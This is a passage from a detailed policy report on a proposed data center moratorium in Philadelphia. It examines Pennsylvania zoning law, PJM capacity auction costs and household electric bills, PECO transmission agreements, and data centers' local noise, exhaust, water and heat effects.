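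A developer would probably respond by citing older cases that do not depend on the Municipalities Planning Code. In *Kline v. Harrisburg* (1949), the city had stopped almost all construction except single-family houses while it prepared a zoning plan. Harrisburg argued that owners could otherwise defeat the plan by getting their projects approved first, and Philadelphia's organizers now make essentially the same argument. The court saw some merit in Harrisburg's argument but told the city to take it to the legislature.

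*Boron Oil* is a more serious problem for the city. Although the borough won, the court warned municipalities not to use a pending ordinance to impose "either a general or selective moratorium." It added that calling "time out" on all development would be "constitutionally impermissible." Philadelphia's charter cannot override that constitutional limit.

The city would have two good replies. The court did not need the warning to decide the case, and the warning's strongest language was about a halt to *all* development, whereas a data center moratorium would leave owners free to build almost anything else their zoning allows. A court might still object if Council repeatedly kept a bill pending just to delay permits.

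A moratorium is therefore legally possible but risky. The most useful precedent would be a past moratorium on building by Philadelphia's Council that survived a lawsuit, but organizers do not appear to have cited one. Moratoriums in other states are much weaker evidence. The court in *Naylor* listed decisions from seven states that had allowed them, including a Louisiana case involving New Orleans, and found that those decisions depended on each state's own law.

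Council could reduce the risk by writing the moratorium as a temporary amendment to the zoning code, with a clear definition and an end date. L&I could then start applying it after the committee vote. A court might still treat the amendment as a moratorium and rule against the city. A developer that had applied during the halt could then ask for a review under the old code. Council would be safer if it passed permanent rules as soon as they were ready, even if the moratorium had years left.

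### The 180-day pause in East Whiteland

Other Pennsylvania municipalities can use a short pause that Philadelphia cannot. The Municipalities Planning Code lets them declare their own zoning ordinances invalid and take up to 180 days to fix them. The court in *Naylor* cited this provision as an example of a power the legislature had expressly granted.

East Whiteland, a Chester County township where residents were fighting a large data center plan, used the procedure in 2026. Its supervisors voted unanimously to stop accepting data center applications while staff rewrote the rules, according to Hoodline's *East Whiteland slams the brakes on mega data hub after neighbors revolt* (2026). The pause covered only new applications, and residents remained unhappy about a data center planned for a Superfund site, a contaminated property in the federal cleanup program. Partly for that reason, they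 proposed a ballot question to add two members to the board, DuChene reported.

State Representative Paul Friel has proposed another six-month pause. According to Pennsylvania House Democrats, it would start when a municipality notified the public of the meeting agenda, and the new rules would apply to anyone who filed during the pause. Developers therefore could not avoid the rules by filing soon after the public notice.

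The bill reached a Senate committee in June. Supporters of a statewide halt thought it was too weak, and Food & Water Watch argued in *PA Senate Committee to Hear Weak Data Center Bill* (2026) that municipalities with zoning could already pause for six months. Friel's bill would still go further than the existing procedure if it set an earlier cutoff. But it would do nothing for Philadelphia if it gave authority only to places under the Municipalities Planning Code.

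### Could the city ban data centers permanently?

A citywide ban would face a different legal problem, because a Pennsylvania municipality can regulate a lawful type of development but generally cannot exclude it. In *Exton Quarries* (1967), for example, the state Supreme Court struck down a township's total ban on quarries. The rule comes from constitutional limits on zoning, so home rule does not exempt Philadelphia.

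The coalition's petition for "No data centers in Philadelphia" would therefore be hard to turn into permanent law. The city would need strong evidence that even small data centers threatened public health or safety, although eight already operate there. A ban on only hyperscale facilities would be easier to defend, because companies could still build smaller ones. But a developer could argue that a hyperscale data center is a separate use, which the city had excluded completely. The result might depend on how well Council explained its size limit.

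A moratorium with an end date is also easier than a permanent ban to defend against a claim of exclusion. That advantage would shrink if Council kept renewing the moratorium, or if members said publicly that they never intended to allow a data center.

Rules that stop short of a ban can still lead to a legal challenge. In Plymouth Township, O'Neill wants to put a data center in ten buildings at a closed steel mill near Conshohocken. He withdrew his first application in 2025 over a legal technicality and resubmitted the plan in May 2026. In July, he challenged the validity of the township's zoning ordinance, claiming it created roadblocks to development, according to WHYY's *Plymouth Township pushes back against proposed Conshohocken data center*.

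Township officials called the challenge an attempt to bully them into approving the project. The council said he had already rejected its criteria for reducing the data center's effects. The proposal was still pending in early November, so it is not yet clear whether the ordinance will survive. But Philadelphia should expect a developer to challenge strict rules as well as a moratorium.

Bethlehem, a city north of Philadelphia, has drafted rules intended to avoid excluding data centers entirely. Fletcher (2026), in *Proposed Zoning Text Amendments*, recommended defining data centers and keeping them out of two kinds of industrial district. In a third kind, a developer could apply for a special exception, but the application would have to include studies and plans for reducing harm. The required distance from a neighboring property would depend on the type of property.

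Philadelphia could do something similar by requiring a special exception for large data centers on I-3 land. Residents would get a neighborhood meeting and a public hearing. The Zoning Board would have to approve a project that met every condition unless objectors proved unusual harm, so Council would need to write strict conditions into the code.

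## Would a pause protect electricity bills?

A pause on data centers in Philadelphia would do little for household electric bills, because most of the increase in those bills comes from PJM's regional power market. It could spare residents part of the cost of new local power lines, but that would probably save a typical household no more than about a dollar a month.

At the September rally, organizer Hannah Sassaman said data centers could add hundreds or even thousands of dollars to electric bills. An increase of hundreds of dollars a year is plausible if prices keep rising across the region, but one data center in Philadelphia would cause very little of that increase.

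### What is in a PECO bill?

A typical PECO household uses 700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. From June 2026, that household's monthly bill was $160.84, according to PECO's *Tariff Electric* (2026). The bill has three main parts, and a large new customer affects each one differently.

| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Approximate monthly cost | How a data center can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
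| Supply | Electricity, and power plants' availability at peak times | $75 | Higher prices across PJM |
| Transmission | High-voltage lines and substations | $7 | New lines and substations |
| Distribution and other charges | Local wires, meters, billing and assistance programs | $79 | Local upgrades the data center does not pay for |

The supply figure comes from a filing by PECO (2026), which set a rate of 10.785 cents per kWh. The transmission figure, about a cent, is less exact. It is the difference between that rate and PECO's "price to compare" of 11.76 cents, which combines supply with transmission.

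PECO does not set the price of electricity supply or profit from it. For households that have not picked another supplier, PECO buys about 99% of the power through contracts that cover both energy and capacity. Suppliers that expect to pay more for capacity bid higher prices, which PECO passes on to those households.

### How PJM sets the price of capacity

Capacity is a commitment by a power plant to be available when demand is highest. PJM buys it separately from the electricity itself, in an auction that works roughly like this:

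1. **PJM forecasts peak demand** for a year that starts on June 1. The forecast includes data centers that utilities expect to connect by then.
2. **It adds a reserve** large enough to keep expected shortages to one day in ten years. For 2028/29 the target reserve was 20%.
3. **Power plant owners offer capacity** at a price. Companies that can cut their customers' electricity use on request may also make offers.
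4. **PJM accepts the cheapest offers first** and continues until supply meets a demand curve, which lets it buy somewhat less when capacity is expensive.
5. **All accepted sellers in an area get the same price.** If an area cannot import enough power from its neighbors, its price can be higher than the rest of PJM's.

PJM normally holds the auction about three years before the delivery year begins, but it held the latest one from June 30 to July 7, 2026, only 23 months before. The price was $325 per megawatt per day in every zone, including PECO's, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The price for the 2024/25 delivery year was $28.92.

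The $325 price was the maximum PJM allowed. The cap resulted from an agreement between PJM and Governor Josh Shapiro and originally covered two auctions. S&P Global (2026) reported that PJM's board decided in February 2026 to extend it to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30. When PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap, the price in most of the region was $554.72, and the total cost rose by $13.3 billion. The simulation gives only a rough estimate, because sellers might have made different offers without a cap.

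Even at the maximum price, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than its target. In 2028 the grid will therefore have a thinner reserve to draw on if a heat wave or a plant failure coincides with peak demand, though blackouts are not certain.

### How much of the cost comes from data centers?

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates how much data centers add to capacity auction costs by rerunning the auction without their demand. It keeps the power plants' offers the same and compares the result with the actual cost. For the latest auction, the difference was $6.3 billion, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

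The company's estimates for the last four auctions add up to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total cost:

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total cost ($ billion) | Attributed to data centers ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 38% |

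Once the price reaches the cap, more data centers increase the shortage but not the price, so the cap limits how much cost the monitor can attribute to them. The falling share therefore does not mean that data centers are putting less pressure on the grid.

The percentages also cover only capacity costs. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*, reported in August that data center load had made up 9% of all PJM wholesale costs so far in 2026, which include energy as well as capacity.

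Much of the capacity cost is for data centers that do not exist yet. In the 2027/28 auction, the monitor attributed $6.2 billion of its $6.5 billion estimate to unbuilt facilities that might open in time, Utility Dive reported. If companies cancel or delay them, households will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

That could easily happen. In July 2026 Exelon, PECO's parent company, cut its estimate of "high probability" large projects from 18 gigawatts to 11, according to *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2026). The office, which represents Maryland's utility customers, asked PJM to adjust its next auction if new information showed the forecast was too high. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone the auction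 planned for December.

### Are data centers really to blame?

*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts more of the blame on PJM. It reconstructs the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimates that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

The amount of capacity PJM requires depends on its own rules as well as on demand. Between the last two auctions, the requirement rose by 3,613 MW. Forecast peak demand rose by about 1,375 MW, largely because of data centers and other large users. Most of the remaining increase in the requirement came from a change in the factor PJM uses to convert peak demand into required capacity.

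Supply has also been slow to respond. New and upgraded power plants added just 525 MW in the latest auction. PJM has blamed an earlier shortfall on supply chain problems as well as data center growth. A New Jersey state report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), argues that investors are reluctant to build because they do not know how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its market. Power producers, who benefit from high prices, say years of artificially low prices discouraged new plants, according to pv magazine USA's *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal*.

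These explanations are mostly compatible with the monitor's. When supply is tight, either fewer data centers or more power plants would lower the price, so some of the same cost can be attributed to both data center demand and a shortage of plants. The monitor's $29.4 billion is a reasonable estimate of what customers would have saved without data centers, if nothing else had changed. It does not rule out other causes or other ways PJM could have reduced the cost.

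### What does capacity cost a household?

The capacity price is in dollars per megawatt per day, so turning it into a monthly bill takes three steps:

1. **Find the monthly price of one kilowatt.** A price of $325 per megawatt is 32.5 cents per kilowatt. Over an average month of 30.4 days, that comes to $9.89.
2. **Estimate how many kilowatts the household is responsible for.** PECO's supply filing gives some street and outdoor lights a capacity credit of 2.993 cents per kWh, presumably because they are off when demand peaks. On 700 kWh, that is $20.95. One kilowatt of capacity cost $10.01 a month at the 2026/27 price, so $20.95 covers about 2.1 kilowatts.
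3. **Multiply the two.** The household pays 2.1 × $9.89, or about $21. State tax brings this to $22.

The credit comes from PECO's rates for small businesses, but households may use relatively more power on hot afternoons. PECO also buys a small amount of household power directly, and capacity makes up 37% of the projected cost of that power. If capacity made up the same share of the cost of all household supply, it would come to about $28 a month.

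Capacity therefore costs a typical household roughly $22 to $28 a month at the capped price, compared with $2 or $3 at the 2024/25 price. If data centers account for 38% of the current cost, they add about $8 to $11 a month to the household's bill, or $100 to $130 a year. The amount is probably a little lower, because some of that 38% pays for the data centers' own capacity.

This is enough to support the low end of Sassaman's claim over a few years. Without the cap, the household would pay another $16 to $20 a month for capacity, and data centers would probably be responsible for much of it.

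The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, has estimated that average bills across PJM could rise by $70 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Massive Bucks data center spurs call to protect consumers*. NRDC attributes the increase mainly to capacity costs. For those costs alone to add $70 to the monthly bill of PECO's typical household, the capacity price would have to rise by another $800 to $1,000 per megawatt per day, which would put it far above even the price in PJM's simulation without a cap. A smaller increase would add $70 for households that use more electricity, but the estimate still looks high for Philadelphia.

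An increase of thousands of dollars is therefore plausible only over many years, and it would result from data centers throughout PJM combined.

### Who pays for new power lines?

PJM assigns the cost of a utility's local transmission projects to customers in that utility's zone, according to how much power they use at peak times. Philadelphia and its suburbs are in the same PECO zone, so customers in both help pay for grid work in Bucks County and would help pay for a new substation in South Philadelphia.

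The $522 million project that PECO has outlined for the Bellwether District could add about $1.20 a month to a household's bill. This estimate assumes that PECO recovers 12% of the cost each year, to cover financing, depreciation, taxes and upkeep, and that the zone's peak demand is 9,000 MW. Customers would then pay $63 million a year, or about $7 per kilowatt of peak demand, and a household responsible for 2.1 kilowatts would pay around $15 a year.

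That is probably near the upper limit. The new customer would also pay transmission charges on its own 500 MW, which would help cover the cost of lines PECO has already built. If those payments were large enough, other customers could even end up paying less.

PECO risks building lines for a customer that never arrives or uses much less power than it requested. It has tried to prevent this by having data centers sign transmission security agreements. According to WHYY's *PECO signs agreements with data centers requiring them to pay*, a data center provides a ten-year letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on its behalf. If the data center does not open or uses less power than expected, PECO can draw on the letter for the missing payments. Tom Bonner, PECO's director of policy, told a City Council hearing that the arrangement was "basically a take-or-pay contract."

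Under a take-or-pay contract, a company that reserves 500 MW but uses only 200 would still have to pay roughly what PECO expected from a 500 MW customer. This fully protects other customers only if the expected payments cover the whole cost of new lines. If PECO expects them to cover only half, other customers pay the other half, even if the company pays everything it owes.

Ten years is also much shorter than the life of a transmission line. If a data center closed in its 11th year, households could still be paying for equipment that PECO built mainly to serve it.

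### The Amazon agreement in Falls Township

PECO had signed at least two of these agreements by spring 2026, for data centers in East Whiteland and Falls Township. The market monitor publicly challenged the Falls Township agreement, which is with Amazon.

PECO and Amazon signed the agreement on September 23, 2025. It was meant to protect other customers from higher transmission costs if the data center contributed less than expected. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, acknowledged that it had some important protections. But he asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to reject it unless PECO could show that the grid could serve the data center "reliably and economically."

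Bowring's objection was mainly about supply. Even if Amazon paid for every wire its data center needed, it could still raise the capacity price for everyone else in PJM. PECO replied that Amazon was responsible for obtaining its own electricity, either from a supplier or from PJM's market. This is true of any large customer, but it does not answer Bowring's objection, because a data center raises other customers' prices by buying from the existing market.

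RTO Insider's *PECO Energy Co* (2026) shows that FERC approved the agreement anyway. PECO accepts that these agreements do not cover supply. Its spokesperson told WHYY that data center growth was putting upward pressure on energy and capacity prices throughout PJM, no matter where companies built the data centers.

PECO's work at Falls Township also shows how it divides connection costs. The company planned two short power lines and related upgrades, costing $8.13 million, to serve an initial 240 MW. It classified about $3.26 million as distribution, which it charges to the customer, and the remaining $4.87 million as transmission, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Letter of Notification of PECO Energy Company* (2026). The commission approved the lines without deciding how PECO could recover their cost.

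The project's first phase needed only new meters and began receiving power in June 2026, according to PECO's slides, *Understanding Data Centers and their Impact on the Electric Grid* (2026). The next phase cannot open until PECO finishes larger transmission upgrades, which the take-or-pay contract supports.

### Could a data center lower distribution rates?

A new data center could, in principle, lower other customers' bills. Most of the cost of poles, local wires and repair crews stays the same when a new customer arrives. If that customer pays more toward the system than it costs to serve, PECO needs less money from everyone else.

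PECO makes a limited version of this argument. It says in its slides that the Falls Township data center will help maintain the local grid by paying distribution rates, like any other large business, and will not raise rates for others. PECO also requires a data center to pay in advance for distribution upgrades, but it subtracts five years of expected distribution revenue from the charge, so the advance payment can be well below the full cost.

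There is no good evidence yet that data centers have lowered anyone's distribution rates in Philadelphia. PECO's slides do not identify any savings, and the Falls Township project had been receiving power for only a few weeks when PECO presented the slides. PECO would also have to pass any savings on to customers, usually in its next rate case.

In its most recent request, on March 30, 2026, PECO asked for another $429 million a year for its electric operations, according to Utility Dive. This would have added $20.08 a month to the typical household's bill in 2027, although PECO's *10 Things to Know* (2026) said separate reductions would offset $2.30 of that starting in April 2027.

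PECO said it needed the money for upgrades to meet power demand and make the grid more reliable during severe storms, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Critics pointed out that customers had already faced increases in 2025 and 2026, and that PECO's net income had risen 48% in 2025, to $814 million. Shapiro demanded that PECO withdraw the request, and it did on April 16. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission approved the withdrawal, but PECO had committed to its current rates only "for the time being."

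A data center moratorium would not stop PECO from requesting a rate increase again. The $20 increase it wanted for distribution is about what the household pays for capacity, and nothing in the public explanation suggests that data centers were the main reason for the request.

### What do state regulators require?

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission has adopted voluntary guidelines for utilities that serve data centers and other large customers. Under the guidelines, a large customer would pay for the infrastructure its project needs and leave a deposit in case the project never opened. The customer could also build some of the infrastructure itself.

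PECO (2025) had already supported similar protections in comments to the commission, where it recommended collateral, minimum charges and exit fees for large customers with special contracts. It opposed letting customers build their own connections without its consent. It also opposed making them bring their own power plants, which it said would require a new state law.

PPL, the utility for much of eastern and central Pennsylvania, has proposed firmer terms in a rate settlement that would put large data centers in their own rate class so that households don't pay for the centers' infrastructure. The companies would have to commit to operating for ten years or pay penalties, and would contribute to a program for low-income customers. A bill that passed the state House would require the commission to write binding statewide rules on grid upgrades and deposits for data centers. The bill was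 waiting in the Senate when WHYY reported on it in spring 2026.

These measures mainly concern the cost of wires. To protect households from higher capacity prices, PJM or the state would have to change how data centers get their electricity.

Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) sets out one way to do this. PJM would remove new data centers from its regular auction. Each one could sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant in its part of the grid or obtain capacity through a separate auction. If it did neither, PJM could require it to cut its power use when supplies were short. The companies that signed a contract would bear the risk if the data center or the power plant failed to open.

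In March 2026, large technology companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep this promise under PJM's current rules, and that a separate auction was the only way to keep it.

PJM has proposed an extra auction to fill its capacity shortage, and told FERC that the auction's success depended on states protecting households from the cost (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Shapiro's standards also ask data centers in Pennsylvania to bring new power supplies, but they apply only to developers who sign.

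### How much would stopping one project save?

A customer wants 500 MW near the Bellwether District, which is less than 2% of the roughly 30,000 MW that PJM expects data centers to add to peak demand between 2024 and 2030, according to Power Magazine.

Removing the project would probably not lower what households pay for capacity while the capacity price is at the cap. PJM would need to buy about 470 MW less, but its latest shortage was 6,831 MW, so the price would almost certainly stay at $325.

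The project would matter more after the cap expires in 2030, since the customer does not want its full 500 MW until 2034. S&P Global modeled a 3% drop in PJM's demand forecast and found that the near-term capacity price fell by about $33 per megawatt per day. The Philadelphia project's 500 MW is about 0.3% of PJM's peak demand. If the effect is proportional, stopping the project would lower the price by about $3.30 and save the typical household about 25 cents a month.

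NRDC's estimate gives a higher figure of about $1.17 a month for 500 MW, if 30,000 MW of data centers added $70 to the average monthly bill. Both calculations assume that each megawatt has the same effect, which may not hold when supplies are very tight. The project could also have a larger local effect if eastern Pennsylvania and its neighbors could not import enough power, because PJM would then set a separate price for them. That did not happen in the latest auction.

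Even these small savings depend on the company not building elsewhere in PJM. A data center built in Bucks County instead of Philadelphia would have almost the same effect on the capacity price, and Philadelphians would still share the cost of any transmission work PECO did for it. If the company built in Virginia instead, Philadelphians would avoid most of the local transmission cost but still pay the higher capacity price.

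Philadelphia's moratorium could contribute to a regional slowdown, but residents would see little benefit unless many other places also stopped data centers. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel cited the growing difficulty of getting local approval as one reason PJM's demand forecast might fall. Exelon's 7-gigawatt reduction is slightly larger than PJM's entire shortage, although some of those projects might not have opened until later.

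A city pause does give residents a kind of control that PECO cannot, because Council may be able to stop a data center through zoning. State law requires PECO to connect any customer in its territory that meets its safety and reliability rules, even if the project would raise bills.

The best cost argument for a pause is that it could delay a large project until better rules are in place. If PJM started requiring data centers to pay for new capacity, or the state passed binding rules on grid costs, a data center that opened in 2030 could add much less to its neighbors' electricity bills than one that opened under the current rules. But Council controls neither decision, and a three-year pause could end before either PJM or the state acted.

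## What would a data center do to its neighbors?

Philadelphia has more control over a data center's noise, exhaust, heat and water use than over its effect on electric bills, because the local effects depend largely on the building's design and its distance from homes. Campaign organizer Hannah Sassaman has warned about noise, heat and natural gas. In its Action Network petition, the campaign also claims that data centers make asthma worse and drain hundreds of thousands of gallons of water a day, "jeopardizing local water supplies."

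The evidence for these claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hum that never stops | Well supported | Cooling equipment runs day and night, though its loudness at a home depends on design and distance |
| Exhaust that can aggravate asthma | Well supported | Diesel and gas engines emit pollutants that irritate the lungs |
| Heavy pollution from natural gas | Depends on design | Backup engines run occasionally, while an on-site power plant runs most of the time |
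| Hundreds of thousands of gallons of water a day | Depends on design | Evaporative cooling could use millions, and dry cooling very little |
| A threat to the city's water supply | Weakly supported | Even a 500 MW facility would probably use less than 3% of it |
| A neighborhood 5 to 15 degrees hotter | Weakly supported | The best air measurements found an average of less than 2°F |

### A hum that never stops

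A data center's fans, pumps and chillers run whenever its servers do, so Sassaman is right that the hum would be constant. Transformers add a steady tone. Backup generators are louder but run only occasionally.

PSR PA, the physicians' group whose education director spoke at the July planning meeting, reports that noise inside data centers can damage workers' hearing in half an hour. That implies a noise level of about 97 decibels, based on the exposure limits that federal health researchers recommend. The level outside is much lower, and the group describes "headaches, stress, and sleep disturbance" among people who live nearby.

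Each increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Doubling the number of identical fans adds only 3 decibels. The level drops by about 6 decibels when the distance from a compact source doubles, if nothing blocks or reflects the sound.

Under Philadelphia's noise code, sound from a business generally may not exceed the background level by more than 5 decibels at the property line of the nearest occupied home. A data center near an expressway or an airport can therefore make more noise during the day than one on a quiet street. But the limit is hardest to meet at night, when traffic drops and the cooling equipment keeps running.

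If the background near a house is 45 decibels at night, the limit is 50. A bank of cooling equipment that produces 65 decibels at 100 feet would meet that limit at about 560 feet. A bank ten times as large would produce 75 decibels at 100 feet and would need about 1,800 feet. Sound walls and quieter fans would shorten both distances. Without them, Allentown's 500-foot setback would be slightly too short for the smaller bank and far too short for the larger one.

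The Bellwether District has room for that kind of distance. If its 1,300 acres formed a square, the middle would be about 0.7 miles from the edge. A data center there might be inaudible from the nearest home, while one beside Grays Ferry could need a lot of soundproofing.

Low-pitched sound is harder to regulate. Inspectors usually measure sound in A-weighted decibels, a scale that discounts low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them. A 60-decibel hum at 100 hertz measures about 41 on this scale. But low frequencies pass through walls more easily than high ones and fade less over long distances, so a hum that barely registers on an inspector's meter could still bother someone in bed.

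Environmental groups have written model rules for this problem. The Sierra Club's *Data Center Model Ordinance* requires an analysis of narrow frequency bands, which would reveal a low hum. It also applies a 5-decibel penalty to sound with a distinct tone and requires permanent monitoring near homes or other sensitive places. PennFuture's model sets separate noise limits for day, evening and night.

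Philadelphia would have to write rules like these itself, because Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) does not regulate noise. DEP states this in its *Information Sheet* on Amazon's data center in Falls Township, Bucks County.

### Exhaust from backup generators

Amazon's Falls Township campus gives an idea of how many generators a hyperscale data center might need. Amazon plans ten buildings totaling 2 million square feet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could a Bucks County Amazon data center be affected by Gov. Shapiro's order?* (2026). DEP approved 76 diesel generators for the first phase. In November 2026 it approved 280 natural gas generators and three more diesel ones, for a total of 359, according to the Bucks County Beacon's *DEP Approves 280 Gas-Fired and 3 Diesel Generators at Falls Township* (2026).

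Most of the diesel generators can produce 2.75 MW each, according to PA Environment Digest Blog's *DEP Issues Air Quality Permit To Amazon Data Services* (2026). The gas engines have 4,287 horsepower each, enough for roughly 3 MW. At 3 MW each, a 140 MW data center in Philadelphia would need about 47 engines to cover its full load, and a 500 MW one about 167, not counting spares.

All of Amazon's generators are for backup. They can run when the main power supply fails and for limited testing and maintenance. Amazon has said it will not use the gas engines to meet peak demand.

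The draft permit, Pennsylvania DEP's *Plan Approval No. 09-0261A*, lists catalysts on the gas engines to reduce carbon monoxide, formaldehyde and nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The 72 largest diesel engines have both catalysts and soot filters.

DEP limits the whole campus to 24.9 tons of NOx a year. Amazon did not ask for a higher limit when it applied for the gas engines, and it will have to limit the total fuel its generators burn to comply. DEP expects the campus's actual NOx emissions to be similar to those of some Pennsylvania hospitals, universities and snack food plants.

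DEP received 1,236 public comments on the gas engines. After the approval, Karen Feridun of the Better Path Coalition, an environmental group, told the Bucks County Beacon that the public had "every right to be concerned." Most of the engines will sit idle on most days, though, so their number is a poor measure of pollution.

Pollution controls make a large difference during a long outage. If a 500 MW data center ran entirely on diesel generators that just met the federal standard for large emergency engines, it could emit about 3.5 tons of NOx an hour and would reach Amazon's annual limit in seven hours. With generators that met the stricter standard for engines in regular use, it would take almost three days to reach that limit. Shapiro's GRID terms would require strict controls, but only for developers that signed them.

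An annual limit also does little to protect people from heavy pollution on a single day. Power failures can happen during heat waves, when the air may already be smoggy, and every generator on a campus could start at once. The city could reduce part of this risk by requiring operators to test only a few generators at a time and postpone tests when air quality is poor.

Rules that protect electricity customers could make data centers run their generators more often. If PJM required data centers to use less grid power during shortages, the data centers would have to stop some computing or switch to another source, such as generators or batteries. Batteries could cover a brief shortage without exhaust. A permit like Amazon's, which allows generators to run only for outages, testing and maintenance, should stop an operator from using them just because power is scarce or expensive.

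### Gas engines that run all year

Sassaman's warning about natural gas applies much better to a data center that makes its own power than to one that uses the grid. DEP approved such a project in Clearfield County in January 2026, where 15 gas engines will supply a computing center, according to The Energy Mag's *Pennsylvania Approves 15 On-Site Gas Generators Backing AI Data Center in Clearfield* (2026). If those 15 engines ran all year, they would total about 131,000 engine-hours, compared with 14,000 for Amazon's 280 gas engines if each ran for 50 hours.

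Developer Brian O'Neill also proposed powering his data center near Conshohocken with on-site natural gas turbines, according to WHYY's *Conshohocken-area residents push back against proposed data center*. O'Neill argued that this would reduce the burden on the electric grid, while opponents worried about the turbines' noise and pollution. On-site generation moves some of a data center's effects from the region's power market to its immediate neighbors.

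A large on-site gas plant would be very hard to run within a NOx limit like Amazon's. To comply, a 500 MW plant operating all year could emit only about 5 grams per megawatt-hour, and a 140 MW plant about 18 grams. Gas engines usually emit several times more than either amount, even with catalysts.

The Philadelphia customer has asked PECO for grid power, and HRP has ruled out a traditional power plant at the Bellwether District, so continuous gas generation there looks unlikely. However, HRP's statement may not cover a row of engines that serves only one tenant. A data center on grid power still causes pollution at the power plants that supply it, but people in Grays Ferry would breathe much less pollution from those plants than from engines next door.

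### What the city's air agency would require

In Philadelphia, the developer would apply to Air Management Services, a division of the health department. The division issues the permits and enforces federal, state and city air pollution rules, according to the Philadelphia Department of Public Health's *Air Management Services Environmental Justice and Public Participation Policy* (2025).

Under state air rules, the developer needs approval before installing the generators and an operating permit to keep running them after a trial period. The agency can limit fuel, running hours and emissions at either stage, and it can require particular pollution controls.

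In places that meet federal air standards, a data center becomes a "major source" of pollution at 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, according to *Data Center Webinar* (2025), by the environmental consulting firm ALL4. In Philadelphia and its suburbs, which have long had too much smog, the threshold for NOx is 25 tons. This lower threshold is probably one reason Marilyn Howarth, the Penn physician, described the city's air rules to Perrin as a significant obstacle.

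A major source has to install the most effective controls available and offset its pollution by paying for reductions elsewhere. Amazon avoided these requirements by accepting a limit of 24.9 tons. A developer in Philadelphia could try the same, so the threshold is more likely to stop a data center that generates its own power than one that has only backup engines.

Philadelphia has additional rules for toxic pollutants. The city's Air Pollution Control Board can decide which substances count as toxic air contaminants and how companies must report them (Philadelphia Air Pollution Control Board, 2023). Formaldehyde from gas engines is an obvious concern. The agency also has a policy on environmental justice and public participation, which should give neighbors a chance to comment on a large project.

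These rules give the city some protection even without a moratorium, but air permits cannot replace zoning, because a developer that keeps its emissions low enough can get a permit even if residents object to the location.

### Health near the two sites

The same exhaust can do more harm in Philadelphia than in Falls Township because more people live close enough to breathe it. Philadelphia has about 12,000 residents per square mile, and Bucks County has about 1,100. If a generator pollutes an area of the same size equally in both places, it affects about 11 times as many people in Philadelphia, and about 22 times as many people with asthma if asthma is twice as common there.

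Actual exposure depends on wind, the height of the exhaust stacks and the distance to the nearest homes. The empty land in the middle of the Bellwether District would give residents some protection, but workers in the district's warehouses and factories would be closer to the exhaust.

Exhaust is also more dangerous for people who are already ill. NOx and soot can narrow inflamed airways, so an amount that a healthy adult might not notice can trigger an asthma attack. People with heart disease are more vulnerable to fine particles. Drexel researchers found high rates of both illnesses near the refinery, so additional exhaust would be riskier in Grays Ferry than in an average neighborhood.

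The public debate has included much less health data on the other neighborhoods. Neither the coalition nor city officials seem to have cited asthma rates for Southwest Philadelphia as a whole or for the area around 2600 Grant Avenue in the Northeast, so the case for extra caution is better documented near the refinery. The Data Center Task Force could supply the missing data fairly easily by mapping asthma hospitalizations around both sites.

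### Does a data center heat the neighborhood?

The 15-degree figure Sassaman gave 6abc probably comes from *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimated that land surface temperatures rose by 2.07°C (3.7°F) on average after a data center opened, and by 9.1°C (16.4°F) in the most extreme case.

The researchers used NASA satellite data from 2004 to 2024 at 500-meter resolution. They started with more than 11,000 data center locations and kept the 8,472 outside very dense urban areas, where other buildings and activities could have affected the results. For each site, they compared the temperature around the opening date with the average for earlier years. They found a rise of 1°C (1.8°F) up to 2.8 miles away and a smaller one up to 6 miles away.

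Satellites measure the temperature of the ground, roofs and treetops, which can be very different from the temperature of the air. On a sunny afternoon, a parking lot can be much hotter than the air a few feet above it. News coverage sometimes blurred this distinction. For example, Paddison reported for CNN that data centers were warming the land by up to 16°F and "making life hotter" for more than 340 million people.

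The blogger Andy Masley argues that the study mostly detected new buildings. A roof or road can be at least 20°C (36°F) hotter than grass on a sunny day. Each square in the satellite data covers about 62 acres, so replacing 6 acres of grass with roofs and pavement would raise that square's average by 2°C. A warehouse or a data center with its servers switched off would have the same effect.

Masley also calculated that even if a 100 MW data center put all its waste heat into the ground within a mile, it would not quite produce the 1.5°C rise that the study found at that distance. Because most of the heat actually rises and blows away, he estimates that waste heat could explain only 1% to 3% of the increase.

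Peter Judge reached a similar conclusion for the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (2026), he wrote that most of the facilities in the study drew only about 10 to 20 MW, too little to explain the result. He expects waste heat to matter more as data centers grow.

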